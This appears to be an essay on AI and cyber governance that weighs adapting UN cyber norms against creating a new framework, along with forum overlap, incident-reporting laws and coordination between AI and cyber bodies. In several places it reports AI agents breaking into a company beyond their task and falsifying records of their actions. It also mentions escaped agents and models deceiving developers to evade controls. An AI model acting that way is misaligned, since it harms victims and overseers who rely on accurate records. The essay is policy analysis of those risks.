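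UNIDIR's *The evolving road from dial ups to qubits* says that governing AI and ICT security together does not clearly fit the five pillars of the UN cyber framework, and recommends further discussion, including in the Global Mechanism. This is a fair reason to doubt that the existing norms already settle the matter, but it does not show that states need a separate framework, since they could add to the pillars instead.

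UNIDIR's *From Cyberspace to AI* (2026), published in September, examines what future talks on military AI can learn from ICT security, with attention to cooperation, accountability and confidence-building. Contact points and test messages should transfer fairly easily, because a commander who misreads an AI-controlled drone needs a quick explanation, much as a hacking victim does. Cyber diplomacy offers fewer lessons on accountability, because states have rarely faced consequences for breaking the norms. UNIDIR's *Agentic AI and International Security* (2026), published in November, examines the risks of AI agents and possible safeguards.

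### The five-step test

Rice and Lindsey Curtet propose a test for deciding whether an AI-driven cyber risk needs a new framework:

1. Check whether the risk falls within the subject matter of existing cyber frameworks.
2. Assess whether existing measures deal with every part of the risk.
3. Identify the gaps, and see whether changes to existing frameworks could close them.
4. Compare the cost of adapting a framework with the cost of creating one.
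5. Choose between them, and plan how to carry out the decision.

The test is provisional. It sets no threshold for how much of a risk existing measures must cover, and it gives no method for weighing a cheap, partial solution against an expensive, complete one. Two careful officials could therefore reach different answers. The test is still useful because anyone who proposes a new body must first explain what the existing ones cannot do.

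Rice and Lindsey Curtet designed the test for deliberate attacks, so applying it to a case where a company's agents break into a foreign firm extends it beyond its original purpose.

**Step 1. Subject matter.** The break-in crosses a border and uses ICT, so states can discuss it in the Global Mechanism, though some may resist. The United States and Israel opposed detailed discussion of AI in the OEWG because they considered it outside the group's mandate, according to *AI In Cyber And The UN’s Role In Competitive Global Disorder*, but they accepted a final report that covered AI threats. No cyber framework clearly covers how the company trained the model and isolated its test.

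**Step 2: existing measures.** Coverage is good for the technical response and poor for finding the cause.

| What has to happen | What exists now | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Someone tells the victim | Contacts between companies and CERTs | Partial: the victim may notice nothing, and the developer may have no duty to tell it |
| The developer stops the agent | The developer's own controls, backed by norm c | Good once the developer knows |
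| The victim repairs its systems | CERTs and software makers | Good where they have enough staff |
| Governments avoid a false accusation | Norm b and the Points of Contact Directory | Partial: about a third of states have named no contact |
| Experts find out why the agent did it | Voluntary reviews by METR and government AI institutes | Poor: the developer decides whom to let in |
| Someone answers for the harm | National courts and cybercrime treaties | Poor: the treaties deal with intentional crimes |

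Both main cybercrime treaties require countries to outlaw *intentional* unauthorised access (see the last row). An employee who told an agent to attack a fictional company did not mean to enter a real one, so there may be no crime for foreign police to investigate. The victim could still sue, but might have to do so in the developer's country.

Mandatory reporting doesn't fill the gap either. As Rice and Lindsey Curtet note, the EU's AI Act requires reports of serious incidents involving high-risk systems. But the Act generally exempts testing before a product reaches the market, which is when these intrusions have happened.

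States could close several of the gaps in existing norms without a new framework. They could agree that norm c covers an intrusion by a private actor if its effects are serious and it would have been unlawful had a state carried it out. UNODA could add a few lines to its draft template for messages between governments, asking whether an AI agent may be involved, who runs it and whether it has stopped.

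States could also spell out the reasonable steps they expect from a government whose companies run dangerous tests. Csernatoni and Pawlak's recommendations to the EU are a good starting point. They include live monitoring of agents, logs of their actions, incident reports and a way to suspend a system whose behaviour changes. National law would have to require companies to warn foreign victims, because the norms do not bind companies.

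Changes to the cyber norms would not explain why an agent attacked. For that, governments would need AI evaluators, whichever framework they chose.

Adapting existing cyber norms to AI would need no new institution and little money. Consensus would be difficult, however, because states could not even adopt a voluntary checklist for carrying out the norms they already have. A new framework would face the same disagreements and more. The 2015 norms came eleven years after the first expert group, and the United States now rejects global AI rules. A new framework would also give small countries another set of meetings to attend. Rice and Lindsey Curtet also warn that broad new agreements could be too rigid to keep up with AI.

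The one real advantage of a new framework would be that states could write it for accidents from the start, instead of stretching words such as "wrongful" and "malicious" to fit them. That doesn't seem worth a decade of negotiation when the existing norms can cover much of what a new framework would.

**Step 5: decision.** States should adapt the cyber norms for warning, contact and repair, and leave model testing and the search for causes to AI bodies. This divides the work between two existing fields, although the test offers only a choice between an old framework and a new one.

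The Mechanism's first thematic group could start by discussing what norm c means, since its opening meeting in December 2026 covers new technology and critical infrastructure. UNODA could then run an exercise in which governments practise telling each other about intrusions caused by their own companies. States could check at the 2030 review conference whether these changes had worked. They could also still develop a new norm, since the UN OEWG's final report reaffirmed that more could be added over time. The case for one would be much stronger if a government learned that a company's AI agents were inside a foreign hospital's computer systems and refused to act because no state had sent them.

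## Duplication and useful overlap between forums

If cyber bodies handle warning and repair after an AI agent's break-in, and AI bodies look for the cause, several forums will discuss the same incident. This is duplication if two bodies do the same task for the same users and neither adds anything. Otherwise it is overlap, which can be useful, although diplomats often call that duplication too.

Overlap between forums is wasteful when they do the same task, but it can be useful when they discuss the same subject for different purposes. If two UN forums each survey the cyber training on offer to the same governments, one of the surveys is a waste of money. But both could discuss a cyber intrusion at a foreign hospital, one to stop two governments from blaming each other and the other to learn how developers should test their AI agents.

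It can be hard to tell whether duplication is useful or wasteful until something fails. The EU's vulnerability database repeats much of the information in the CVE system, and few people would normally miss it. But a second database would have been very important if the US contract supporting CVE had lapsed in April 2025.

### Regime complexes and forum shopping

Political scientists use the term "regime complex" for a set of institutions that partly overlap, with none in charge of the others. Raustiala and Victor (2004) introduced it in *The Regime Complex for Plant Genetic Resources* to describe how separate agreements on farming, trade, patents and the environment all affected who could own plant genes. Nye (2014) applied the idea to cyberspace in *The Regime Complex for Managing Global Cyber Activities*, and thought a single overarching regime was unlikely any time soon.

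When forums overlap, governments tend to choose the one where they expect to do best, a practice known as forum shopping. In a case it began in 1996, the United States successfully challenged Canada's restrictions on foreign magazines at the World Trade Organization. It could have used the North American Free Trade Agreement, but that agreement had an exemption for cultural industries.

A government that dislikes all the existing venues can try to create another. In *Contested Multilateralism*, Morse and Keohane (2014) call this competitive regime creation. Russia's campaign for a UN cybercrime treaty is an example.

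Scholars disagree about who gains from overlapping forums, and two of their arguments fit the cyber talks. *The Regime Complex for Climate Change* (Keohane and Victor, 2011) argues that loosely linked institutions can adapt more easily than one comprehensive body. *The Power and Peril of International Regime Complexity* (Drezner, 2009) argues that powerful states benefit most, because they have enough lawyers and diplomats to work in several venues at once.

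A second venue helps most when one or two states are blocking the first. In 1996, UN talks that required consensus failed to ban anti-personnel landmines. Canada then invited willing governments to negotiate separately, and 122 of them signed a ban in Ottawa the following year. The United States, Russia and China stayed out, so the treaty was strong but did not bind some of the states that mattered most. Nemanja Malisevic of Microsoft, interviewed for Digital Watch's *Breaking down the OEWG's legacy* (2025), suggests that governments look at such agreements for ideas on cyber security, since a few states can hold up anything in a consensus forum.

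### The two UN cyber groups of 2019–21

The UN has already run two cyber forums side by side, because it passed rival resolutions in 2018. The American resolution, which set up another GGE, got 138 votes, and the Russian one, which set up the OEWG, got 119. The UN has 193 members, so at least 64 states voted for both.

The groups' sponsors sought forums that suited their own interests. *Regulating Cyberspace* (Marconi and Greco, 2025) reports that the United States, Australia, Canada and the EU did not want the OEWG to be the only venue and feared that state sovereignty would dominate its discussions. Russia presented the OEWG as a way to avoid "club agreements" among a few powerful countries. The Philippines urged the two sponsors to work together so that the groups would not duplicate each other's work.

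On paper, the groups repeated each other a good deal. Both discussed norms, confidence-building and international law.

| | GGE | OEWG |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 25 states | Any UN member |
| Meetings | Closed, with no public summaries | Largely open |
| Agreed its report | May 2021 | March 2021 |
| Main contribution | Detailed guidance on each of the eleven norms | Endorsement of the existing framework by all members |

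According to Marconi and Greco, the OEWG largely restated earlier GGE reports and moved unresolved matters into a chair's summary that states did not have to approve. The earlier reports came from small groups of experts, so the clearest benefit of the overlap was that governments that had never had a seat in those groups accepted the conclusions in their own names. This weakened the complaint that a small, exclusive group had written the norms.

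The GGE's report noted that international humanitarian law, which protects civilians and others in war, applies in armed conflict. The OEWG could not agree on this and left it out of its consensus report. Christina Rupp of the think tank Interface told Digital Watch in 2025 that states in the next OEWG were still divided over whether to mention their discussions of the subject. Without the GGE, the UN might still have no agreed statement on it.

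The burden of duplication is harder to measure. Small GGE members such as Mauritius and Uruguay had to staff two negotiations. Most other small states could not attend the GGE and had no public record of its discussions. Katherine Getao, a researcher at DiploFoundation, told Digital Watch that the OEWG's agenda and documents grew as more countries took part and became less coherent than the GGE's.

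The overlap probably helped on balance, but the groups could easily have reached contradictory conclusions about, say, due diligence, which would have let each government quote the report it preferred. In late 2021 Russia and the United States jointly sponsored a resolution that welcomed both reports and left the second OEWG as the only forum.

States have wanted to avoid a repeat ever since. When the OEWG finished in July 2025, its chair warned that reopening the text could derail the move to a "single-track" mechanism, according to Digital Watch. The African Group used the same phrase a year later. "Single-track" means one UN forum for cyber security between states, and nobody who used the phrase was proposing to merge that forum with the AI talks.

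### What states asked for in July 2026

UNIDIR lists avoiding duplication of other UN work, such as talks on AI governance, among the main requests in the Global Mechanism's first debate on threats. The speakers did not all mean the same thing by this. The United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism on Information and Communications* (2026), an automatic transcript of the 20 July debate, includes several of their statements.

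Estonia, whose ambassador was then co-chairing the Global Dialogue, said the Mechanism was not the place to negotiate international rules on AI governance. It still wanted the thematic group to consider how AI helps attackers, and how attackers manipulate or poison AI systems. Switzerland said the Mechanism should not duplicate the Global Dialogue, and saw no need for new norms or confidence-building measures specific to AI.

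Türkiye also promised to avoid duplication, but then proposed that the Mechanism consider voluntary norms for developing and deploying highly capable AI models, and who should have access to the most sensitive capabilities. The AI summits and the G7 already work on such norms, so the Mechanism would struggle to address them without repeating that work. Türkiye's proposal for structured sharing of information about AI-enabled incidents fits the Mechanism much better, because governments need that information to avoid blaming the wrong state.

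New Zealand came closest to offering a usable test. It said the next day that the Mechanism should take up only the AI issues on which it is uniquely well placed to add value, according to the United Nations transcript. The one issue New Zealand named was a shared understanding of what AI means for cyber security.

Brazil complained about a different kind of overlap, in which groups of like-minded countries were discussing ransomware, intrusion tools and AI's effects on cyber security outside the UN, in what it called "echo chambers". It wanted these discussions brought into the Mechanism. A group of 30 governments and a UN forum might well reach the same conclusion about ransomware, but by the definition used here, the UN discussion would still add something, because countries outside the group would have a say.

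The repeated calls to avoid duplication carry a risk, because any state that dislikes a subject can say it belongs in another forum. Digital Watch's *UN OEWG concludes, paving way for permanent cybersecurity mechanism* recounts that OEWG members had already argued over how far their mandate covered cybercrime, disinformation and data governance. If an army's AI agent broke into a foreign power company, for example, the Global Dialogue could not discuss it because the Dialogue is limited to non-military matters. If delegates at the Mechanism then treated AI as the Dialogue's business, the case might be discussed only informally, in the UN exchanges on military AI.

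### The burden on small delegations

Small countries have the most to lose from real duplication. EU Cyber Direct describes a delegation without enough staff to cover two parallel groups as "formally included and practically excluded". It was referring only to the Mechanism's own thematic groups, and AI meetings would add to the workload.

At the July session, Bosnia and Herzegovina's delegate thanked Germany for supporting the delegate's participation. Singapore asked for a few topics so that small states could prepare with the resources they have. The Netherlands wanted the thematic groups to report to the plenary orally, because negotiating written recommendations would take up time and staff that smaller delegations lack. Germany and Brazil wanted written recommendations, which would probably carry more weight than oral reports but take more work to produce.

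Meeting time is also scarce. On the first afternoon, the chair had an hour and a quarter left for 40 delegations that wanted to speak about threats, according to the United Nations transcript. When the meeting closed, 29 were still waiting. The next morning, Egypt argued that the thematic groups would waste time by repeating the plenary's discussion of threats. Duplication is therefore a problem within a single forum as well as between forums.

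In AI governance, however, most countries have been invited to too few forums. Rice and Lindsey Curtet note that a UN advisory body reviewed seven AI initiatives outside the UN and found that seven countries belonged to all of them and 118 belonged to none. For those 118, a universal AI forum is the first chance to take part, even if it covers some of the same topics as the G7. They would gain little from closing it to reduce duplication.

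### Reporting one intrusion under several laws

Overlap affects companies and hospitals more directly, because cyber laws and AI laws can require them to report the same event separately. The table compares the main rules in the EU, California and New York as of early December 2026.

| Rule | Who reports | What triggers a report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, NIS2 | Organisations in critical sectors | A significant cyber incident | Early warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72 hours, final report within a month of that notice |
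| EU, AI Act (most capable general-purpose models) | Developers | A serious incident | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code sets 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| EU, AI Act (high-risk systems) | Providers | A serious incident | Usually 15 days, but 10 for a death and 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure; main high-risk duties postponed to December 2027 or later |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
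| California, data-breach law | Businesses holding residents' personal data | Someone acquires the data without permission | 30 days to tell the people affected |
| New York, RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | A "critical safety incident" | 72 hours, from 1 January 2027 |
| New York, financial cyber rules | Banks, insurers and other licensed firms | A serious cyber incident | 72 hours |

Suppose an American company's AI agent breaks into a European hospital's systems, copies patient records and disrupts care so badly that a patient is injured. This one intrusion could require five reports. The hospital has to warn its national cyber authorities within 24 hours and, under the GDPR, the EU's privacy law, tell the data-protection authority within 72 hours. The developer may also have to report to the EU's AI Office, to California and, from January, to New York.

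The hospital's report and the developer's report to the AI Office overlap usefully. The hospital knows which machines stopped working, so a CERT can warn other hospitals the same day. The developer knows what the agent was told to do but may need a week or more to work out why it went further. OpenAI took several days just to discover that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. A 24-hour deadline suits the hospital's report, but the developer's should have a longer one.

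The two American state reports are much closer to duplication. New York's law follows California's closely, and both apply to the largest developers. The reports are not strictly duplicates, because each goes to a different state government, but companies face the same task twice. Most will probably write one report to meet the shorter deadline.

Lawmakers anticipated some of this duplication. The AI Act narrows the reporting duty for certain high-risk systems if their providers already have equivalent duties under other EU laws. California can let developers follow a federal reporting rule instead of its own if the federal rule is at least as strict. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a single entry point for reports under NIS2, the GDPR and several other laws, but not the AI Act.

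The same laws can also leave a serious intrusion unreported. California's definition of a critical safety incident covers stolen model weights or loss of control of a model only if someone is hurt or killed. It also covers catastrophic harm, and a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Nobody was physically hurt in the Hugging Face attack. The agents falsified some records of their actions, but lawyers could dispute whether that met the deception test. A developer could therefore have to file several reports about a minor injury but none to California about a takeover of another company's server.

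### One forum or several

A single international forum for AI and cyber security would have advantages. A small country could send one official, and no government could avoid an awkward question by saying that it belonged in another forum. Rice and Lindsey Curtet warn that specialised processes tend to become silos, whose participants work on similar problems without sharing what they learn and still leave gaps.

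A 2025 consultation of the Paris Call community, the supporters of a cyber security initiative launched in 2018, appears to show some support for overlap between forums. Respondents wanted both a new AI forum and broader ICT forums, and said that AI would need several complementary mechanisms.

The survey is weak evidence, though. Its 50 respondents, mostly European and North American, came from only 20 countries, so it provides little evidence about the views of the small states that would bear most of the burden. A third of respondents described their own expertise in AI as basic. They answered in January and February 2025, before either the Global Dialogue or the Global Mechanism existed and well before AI agents broke into outside companies. Rice and Lindsey Curtet do not give percentages for this question in their text. The most informative result may be that respondents also wanted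 a new forum for AI, although they were drawn from a cyber initiative and might have been expected to favour cyber forums.

The experience of 2019–21 is better evidence, and it supports keeping the forums separate. Under consensus, one objection in a merged forum could stop work on both subjects, and there would be no second forum where it could continue. The merged forum would also need attendance rules, and if it adopted the Mechanism's, a single government could exclude the AI companies and researchers who know most about why an agent misbehaved.

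The case for separate forums is weaker for a country with only one official to cover both, and it depends on the forums' tasks staying distinct. But merging them would not quickly save that official's time, because states would first have to agree on whether the new body could discuss military uses of AI. They settled that question for the Global Dialogue by excluding the subject.

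## How an AI governance forum could work with cyber bodies

Keeping AI and cyber forums separate will save officials' time only if each forum leaves some of the work to the other. It is easier to split the work by task than by subject, because an AI agent that hacks a hospital is a proper subject for both forums, and both would end up working on it. Someone has to test the model and someone has to warn the hospital, and the same body is rarely good at both tasks.

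Two AI forums could handle most of the AI side of this coordination. The network of national AI institutes has staff who can test models, but it has only ten members. The Global Dialogue is open to every country but meets for only two days a year. According to *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026), the UN gave the Dialogue no new money from its regular budget, so the Dialogue relies on voluntary contributions and help from existing offices.

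The table shows one possible division of work. The last column shows whether each entry is something the bodies already do, a published proposal, or an inference from the bodies' mandates and past incidents.

| Task | Who should lead | What an AI forum adds | What it should leave alone | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding model capabilities | National AI institutes | Comparable test results, explained to countries that have no institute | Working exploits and details of unfixed flaws | Testing by institutes: existing practice. A global testing framework: proposal. Keeping exploits out of the forum: inference |
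| Setting expectations for states | The Global Mechanism | Evidence on how AI agents behave, and expectations for companies | The meaning of the cyber norms, and accusations against states | The Mechanism's lead: existing practice. Reviewing each norm for AI: proposal. Leaving companies to AI forums: inference |
| Handling live incidents | CERTs and the companies involved, with diplomats where needed | Emergency arrangements beforehand and a search for causes afterwards | Running the response | The CERTs' lead: existing practice. Crisis support from AI institutes: proposal. Emergency access to models: inference |
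| Fixing flaws | Software maintainers, with CERTs as go-betweens | Pressure on AI companies to pay for checking and repair | Individual flaws | The maintainers' lead: existing practice. Public funding: proposal. Pressure through an AI forum: inference |
| Building capacity | The second thematic group and the GFCE for cyber skills; the Global Dialogue for AI skills and computing power | Security training within AI projects | Surveys of cyber assistance | Separate programmes: existing practice. Joint work: proposal. This particular split: inference |

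### What models can do

The institutes should lead on assessing model capabilities because they already run the tests. A cyber diplomat needs to know roughly what level of network defence a model can overcome, what an attempt costs and how soon criminals will have an equally capable model. A CERT would also want to know which techniques the model tends to use, but neither the diplomat nor the CERT needs a working exploit from an AI forum.

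Nine governments and nine companies accepted part of this on 9 November 2026, when they signed a declaration in Paris, published in full in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). They agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository. The governments included France, the United Kingdom, Japan and Sierra Leone, and the companies included Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The French presidency's posting, Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), has a title that is easy to confuse with that of the 2018 cyber security initiative.

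The standard format addresses one worry, that test results could teach attackers something. But the signatories decide for themselves what is sensitive, so a company could label an embarrassing result sensitive. An outside evaluator who has seen both the full and redacted versions can at least confirm that nothing important is missing, as METR did after OpenAI redacted its report on the Hugging Face break-in.

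Companies also hold much of the evidence on how attackers use AI. In March 2026 the Paris Peace Forum, a French non-profit that runs an annual conference on international cooperation, brought together INTERPOL, Microsoft, Google's threat intelligence staff and others to discuss this evidence. The Paris Peace Forum's *Bridging the evidence gap on AI misuse and Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that participants found it fragmented, partly because AI developers see the misuse of their own models while others see different parts of an attack.

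In July the Paris Peace Forum (2026) launched a network called INTAiC to put those pieces together. Contributors from the AI and cyber communities use a common method to produce one regularly updated account of how AI is changing cyberattacks. The project also looks for ways to fund more independent testing. Paris Peace Forum's *Unlocking Public-Interest Research on Cyber Capable AI* (2026), which drew on consultations with researchers and funders in ten countries, found that this research is split between communities that produce little shared knowledge.

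INTAiC can't make a company hand anything over, so its contributors, which include Microsoft and several security companies, can choose what to share. The Paris signatories promised employees confidential channels for reporting serious risks, and these might reveal some of what a company would rather keep quiet. Otherwise, governments that want the evidence will have to require it by law, which no forum discussed here can do.

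Camelli and de Mooij propose a more formal approach, a global framework for testing frontier models with shared risk categories and agreed thresholds for disclosure. The UN's Scientific Panel and national regulators would help write it. China has separately proposed global tests of cyber risk. The two proposals are similar enough that the Dialogue could discuss them together. However, American companies have little reason to submit their models to a system their government opposes.

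### Expectations for states and companies

On the first day of the Global Mechanism's July plenary, the Paris Peace Forum and the French foreign ministry held a roundtable on AI at the UN. Singapore's director for international cyber policy made the useful suggestion of going back through the 2015 norms and asking what each means for AI as a tool, a target and a threat, according to United Nations' *Navigating the Challenges of AI in Cyberspace* (2026), an automatic transcript. ASEAN had already gone through the norms when it wrote its checklist, asking what each requires a country to do and what capacities the country needs to do it.

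This is work for the Mechanism, where all states can discuss both the norms and military uses of AI. It would also keep the discussion fairly narrow. Giacomo Persi Paoli of UNIDIR warned the roundtable that governments will make no progress if they treat "AI and cyber" as a single theme, and advised them to pick a few priorities. Two days later, the digital rights group Access Now proposed a sensible boundary to the plenary. According to CADE's *Access Now urges UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security*, the group wanted the Mechanism to concentrate on AI's cyber security risks, such as threats to the confidentiality of data and the availability of systems, while other UN processes continue their own work on AI.

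The norms apply to states, but companies run most of the agents that have caused trouble so far. One participant at the roundtable asked how anyone could impose norms on companies that have become so powerful. Persi Paoli replied that UNIDIR was working with states and companies on a framework for responsible industry behaviour in military AI, and that something similar could work for cyber. The framework is meant to clarify what each side can reasonably expect of the other, without creating new commitments. AI forums have already gone a little further with companies. The developers that signed the Paris declaration promised to have mechanisms for shutting down their models, including during training and internal use.

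An AI forum can therefore lead on what developers should do before and during a risky test. It should then tell the Mechanism which precautions are feasible, so that diplomats can decide what a responsible government should require of its companies.

### Live incidents and the Chatham House plan

AI officials can help a CERT most by making arrangements before an incident. When Hugging Face investigated the July break-in, it could not use the leading commercial models to analyse the attack because their safeguards blocked the work. A Hugging Face researcher told the roundtable that the company used open-weight models instead, which also kept its passwords and other secrets on its own systems. Hugging Face employs unusually many people who can do this, but a hospital or a small country's CERT probably employs none.

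An AI forum could get developers to agree to give incident responders emergency access to models with fewer restrictions. Attackers would pretend to be responders, so developers would have to check CERTs' identities in advance. Some developers already offer vetted access to defenders, but each runs its own scheme, and a CERT shouldn't have to apply for access during an attack.

The British think tank Chatham House wants AI institutes to do much more in a crisis. Its paper *In the face of growing AI cyber threats*, published on 3 June 2026, is addressed to "middle powers", meaning countries with some influence but without the leading AI companies of the United States or China. Chatham House prefers that these countries coordinate with one another rather than align with one of the two by offering data, energy or preferential treatment in return for access to its models. It argues that alignment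 doesn't guarantee access to the best models in a crisis. Later that month, the US government temporarily cut off foreign users of Anthropic's newest models, which is some evidence for this.

The plan has three parts:

- **Institutions:** the network of AI institutes would share information about threats and support response teams that work across borders.
- **Interests:** countries would form information-sharing groups with companies, as the cyber security industry has done, and negotiate with AI developers as a bloc. Developers need their customers' trust and want to avoid disruption across whole systems.
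- **Diplomacy:** Switzerland, Singapore or the United Kingdom would host private channels for use in a crisis, especially if talks between the United States and China stall.

Evaluators from the institutes could tell a response team what an escaped agent is likely to try next, but they should not run the response. Chatham House itself accepts that the network was not built for political action. The network also has few members, and the British institute has since caused an incident of its own. A hospital in a country outside the network would still depend on its national CERT.

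The argument about bargaining power looks optimistic. The EU is about as strong a bloc as middle powers could hope to form, but its cyber security agency still waited roughly three months to use Mythos. Sharing information is more promising because companies gain from it too. A developer that hears from hospitals how attackers are using its model can improve its safeguards.

Private channels address the hardest problem, rivalry between the major powers. If an American company's AI agent got into a Chinese power company, a group of middle powers could do little directly. The planned US-China channel would be the obvious route, but its terms are still vague. If it failed, a trusted third country could pass messages. Switzerland or Singapore would probably suit China better than the United Kingdom, a close American ally that also coordinates the institutes' network. Even a good intermediary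 can only pass on what one side says, and the other may not believe it.

### Fixing flaws

Maintainers and CERTs should stay in charge of repairs, and no AI forum should collect unfixed flaws. A forum can press the AI companies whose models have sent maintainers so many reports to check more findings before reporting them, pay for more of the repairs, and slow their reporting when a project asks. The Frontier AI Safety Commitments and the Paris declaration show that developers will sign promises of similar scope, although neither gives governments much power to enforce them.

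Demanding faster fixes could do harm. The head of the Cloud Security Alliance, an association of security practitioners, told the roundtable that constant automatic patching can itself cause disruption, for example where software controls a pipeline or a rocket launch. Officials who mostly deal with AI companies may not know this, which is another reason to leave the timing of patches to the people who run the equipment.

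### López and the limits of a shared chair

The two fields have already tried one means of coordination, which is having the same person help lead both processes. On 31 October 2025, the president of the General Assembly appointed Egriselda López, El Salvador's UN ambassador, co-chair of the first Global Dialogue, according to Camelli and de Mooij. Digital Watch's *1st meeting of the organisational session of the Global Mechanism* (2026) reports that states elected her chair of the Global Mechanism on 30 March 2026, although Russia had objected to the procedure before the vote. Her mandate at the Dialogue ended when she and her co-chair published their summary on 8 September, so she held both posts for a little over five months.

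The two forums held their first substantive sessions in those months, only two weeks apart. This gave her an excellent opportunity to carry ideas from one to the other, but the published results show little sign that she did. The Dialogue's areas of convergence do not include security. The first thematic group's programme leaves room for AI, but many delegations had raised the subject without her prompting.

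While she still held both posts, EU Cyber Direct called the arrangement a "possibly fleeting" advantage, and it did prove short-lived. EU Cyber Direct also argued that the two conversations would run in parallel unless somebody designed a connection between them.

López remains chair of the Mechanism until the end of 2027. Her successors at the Dialogue are Cha Ji-hoon of South Korea and Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis, according to The Korea Herald's *S. Korea's UN envoy named co-chair of global AI governance dialogue* (2026). Neither of their countries leads one of the Mechanism's thematic groups. South Korea provides a weaker link, because it belongs to the network of AI institutes and has participated actively in the Mechanism.

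A shared chair has two weaknesses that more effort by the chair could not have fixed. The posts change hands on different schedules, so whether one person holds both at once is partly luck. A chair also has to look neutral. China had already complained about López choosing the thematic groups' leaders, and it would probably have complained more if she had brought the Dialogue's conclusions into the Mechanism on her own authority.

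Staff could provide a more durable link. UNODA supports the Mechanism, and the UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, set up in 2025, coordinates digital policy across the organisation. One official in each office could keep a shared calendar and brief every new chair on the other forum. This is an inference, but it resembles the mechanism between UN agencies that Camelli and de Mooij want governments to compare with a council and an observatory in an options paper. The agency model would be the cheapest of the three if it used existing staff, but officials can't put anything on an agenda unless a chair or a government wants it there.

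### Agendas and experts

EU Cyber Direct proposes that the two forums cross-reference their agendas where AI and cyber risks meet. For example, the Scientific Panel might brief the Mechanism on AI agents before its discussion of power grids, and the Dialogue might begin its security session with a summary of what states said in New York. The Panel has to present its findings at every Dialogue and has started publishing shorter thematic briefs, according to the Center on International Cooperation, so some of the material will exist anyway.

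States have already adopted the agenda for the Mechanism's 2027 plenary, and changing it would require consensus. López could more easily mention AI in the guiding questions she circulates to the thematic groups. Cha and Williams can choose the Dialogue's main topics, so they could include AI. Neither step would require a vote, though delegations could still complain.

The two agendas have so far been largely separate. A speaker from Access Now told the roundtable that the only session in Geneva explicitly about AI and cyber security was a side event that Access Now had helped organise. Persi Paoli said that the Dialogue had kept well away from international security, although its discussions of safe AI inevitably touched on related problems. He asked for the two processes to coordinate, or at least communicate. France's digital ambassador, Clara Chappaz, also wanted each to contribute to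 the other.

A cross-reference, like a call to avoid duplication, can become a polite way to drop a subject. Each cross-reference should therefore name the question the other forum is supposed to answer, and the sending forum should keep the subject on its agenda until it gets an answer.

EU Cyber Direct also suggests a shared pool of technical experts. The Mechanism already asks states to nominate experts for its thematic groups, so it could add people who test AI models and let the Dialogue use the same list. AI officials could then learn from a CERT engineer why hospitals patch slowly, and an evaluator could explain to diplomats why an AI agent didn't follow its instructions.

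States could ruin this by vetoing participants. At the roundtable, a representative of FIRST complained that states had blocked quite a few leading cyber security organisations from the Mechanism. EU Cyber Direct wants published criteria for choosing experts, regional balance, and a record of objections and the reasons for them. These demands are reasonable, but the states that like the present rules would have to agree to them.

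To get round this problem, Persi Paoli suggested that governments consult experts at home and in their regions and bring what they learn to New York, since even perfect rules would give outsiders only about ten days a year in meetings. No state can veto whom another government consults. EU Cyber Direct similarly wants national platforms for consultation and a community of officials and experts that keeps working between sessions. This approach would work less well for countries with few AI specialists. EU Cyber Direct expects wealthy European and North American organisations to dominate unless somebody pays for others to take part, and the record of most international expert groups suggests that it is right.

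### Contacts, exercises and incident terms

The officials listed in the UN's Points of Contact Directory may not know whom to call at an AI company. Governments could add an AI contact who can reach their country's developers and AI institute at any hour. This suggestion is an inference from the Hugging Face case, where OpenAI's role was discovered slowly even though no national border hindered the process.

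The extra contact would matter most in the few countries with large AI developers. If UNODA asked every government for one, the directory would probably get more unanswered entries, which are already a problem, and small states would list the same official three times. The contact might also be able to reach a company's head of security at any hour but have no power to make the company stop a test.

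Joint exercises would show whether these contacts work. UNODA already runs exercises for people in the directory, and could add an AI company and an evaluator to one of them. The exercise might begin with a hospital that detects an intruder working far faster than a person could and doesn't know who sent it. The participants would have to find the developer of the AI agent responsible, stop the agent and avoid accusing the wrong country.

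Exercises are good at exposing communication failures within organisations as well as between them. If a company had to answer a CERT's questions within an hour, it might well discover that its teams fail to pass on warnings, as OpenAI's did before the Hugging Face break-in. But governments don't like to show rivals how slowly they respond, so they may send junior staff to follow a script. Publishing only the overall response times would make it easier to take part honestly, though it would also shield the worst performers from scrutiny.

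The Paris signatories recognised the value of classifying incidents consistently and sharing timely information about serious cyber incidents and what they call "AI control incidents", but they did not promise a common classification. They also want rapid alerts that build on existing cyber security arrangements, which is sensible because a separate alert system for AI would give CERTs one more system to monitor. The signatories said only that it would be worth exploring whether a new cooperation mechanism would help.

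Agreeing on terms will be slow, because definitions often determine who has to report and who might have to pay. Governments could begin with a short set of facts that every report should contain: who ran the AI system, whether anyone told it to enter the computers it entered, what it reached and whether it is still active. A bank regulator and an AI institute could then keep different definitions of an incident and still understand each other's reports. This would not get companies to report incidents they want to hide.

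### Joint capacity-building and the fear for development

Camelli and de Mooij cite ITU figures showing that more than 150 countries have no AI computing hub. These countries' governments have good reason to worry that security will crowd out development at the Global Dialogue, which has little time or money for either.

EU Cyber Direct nevertheless wants the two fields to treat capacity-building as a single problem, since mostly the same countries are behind in both. Persi Paoli gave what is probably a better reason, which is that countries are rushing to put AI into health care, water supply and the courts, and tend to treat the security of these systems as an afterthought. A clinic gains little from an AI system that leaks its patients' records, and security is very difficult to add once a system is in wide use.

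This argument implies that development projects should include security. For example, a grant that helps a health ministry buy an AI system could also pay for testing the system and training the national CERT on prompt injection. Persi Paoli said that experts disagree about whether attacks on AI systems need an entirely new response plan, and that the answer is probably somewhere between the two views. If so, CERTs need some additional training, but no new institution is needed.

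In a joint programme, a donor can count one project towards two promises, or relabel development money as security money. A course on incident response also does not meet a country's need for a data centre. The Dialogue should therefore keep money for computing power separate and limit joint work to training and the secure use of AI. The Mechanism's second thematic group can survey existing cyber assistance, as the African Group and Brazil have asked, and pass the results to the Dialogue to avoid a second survey.

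### One incident, from the first hour to the next Dialogue

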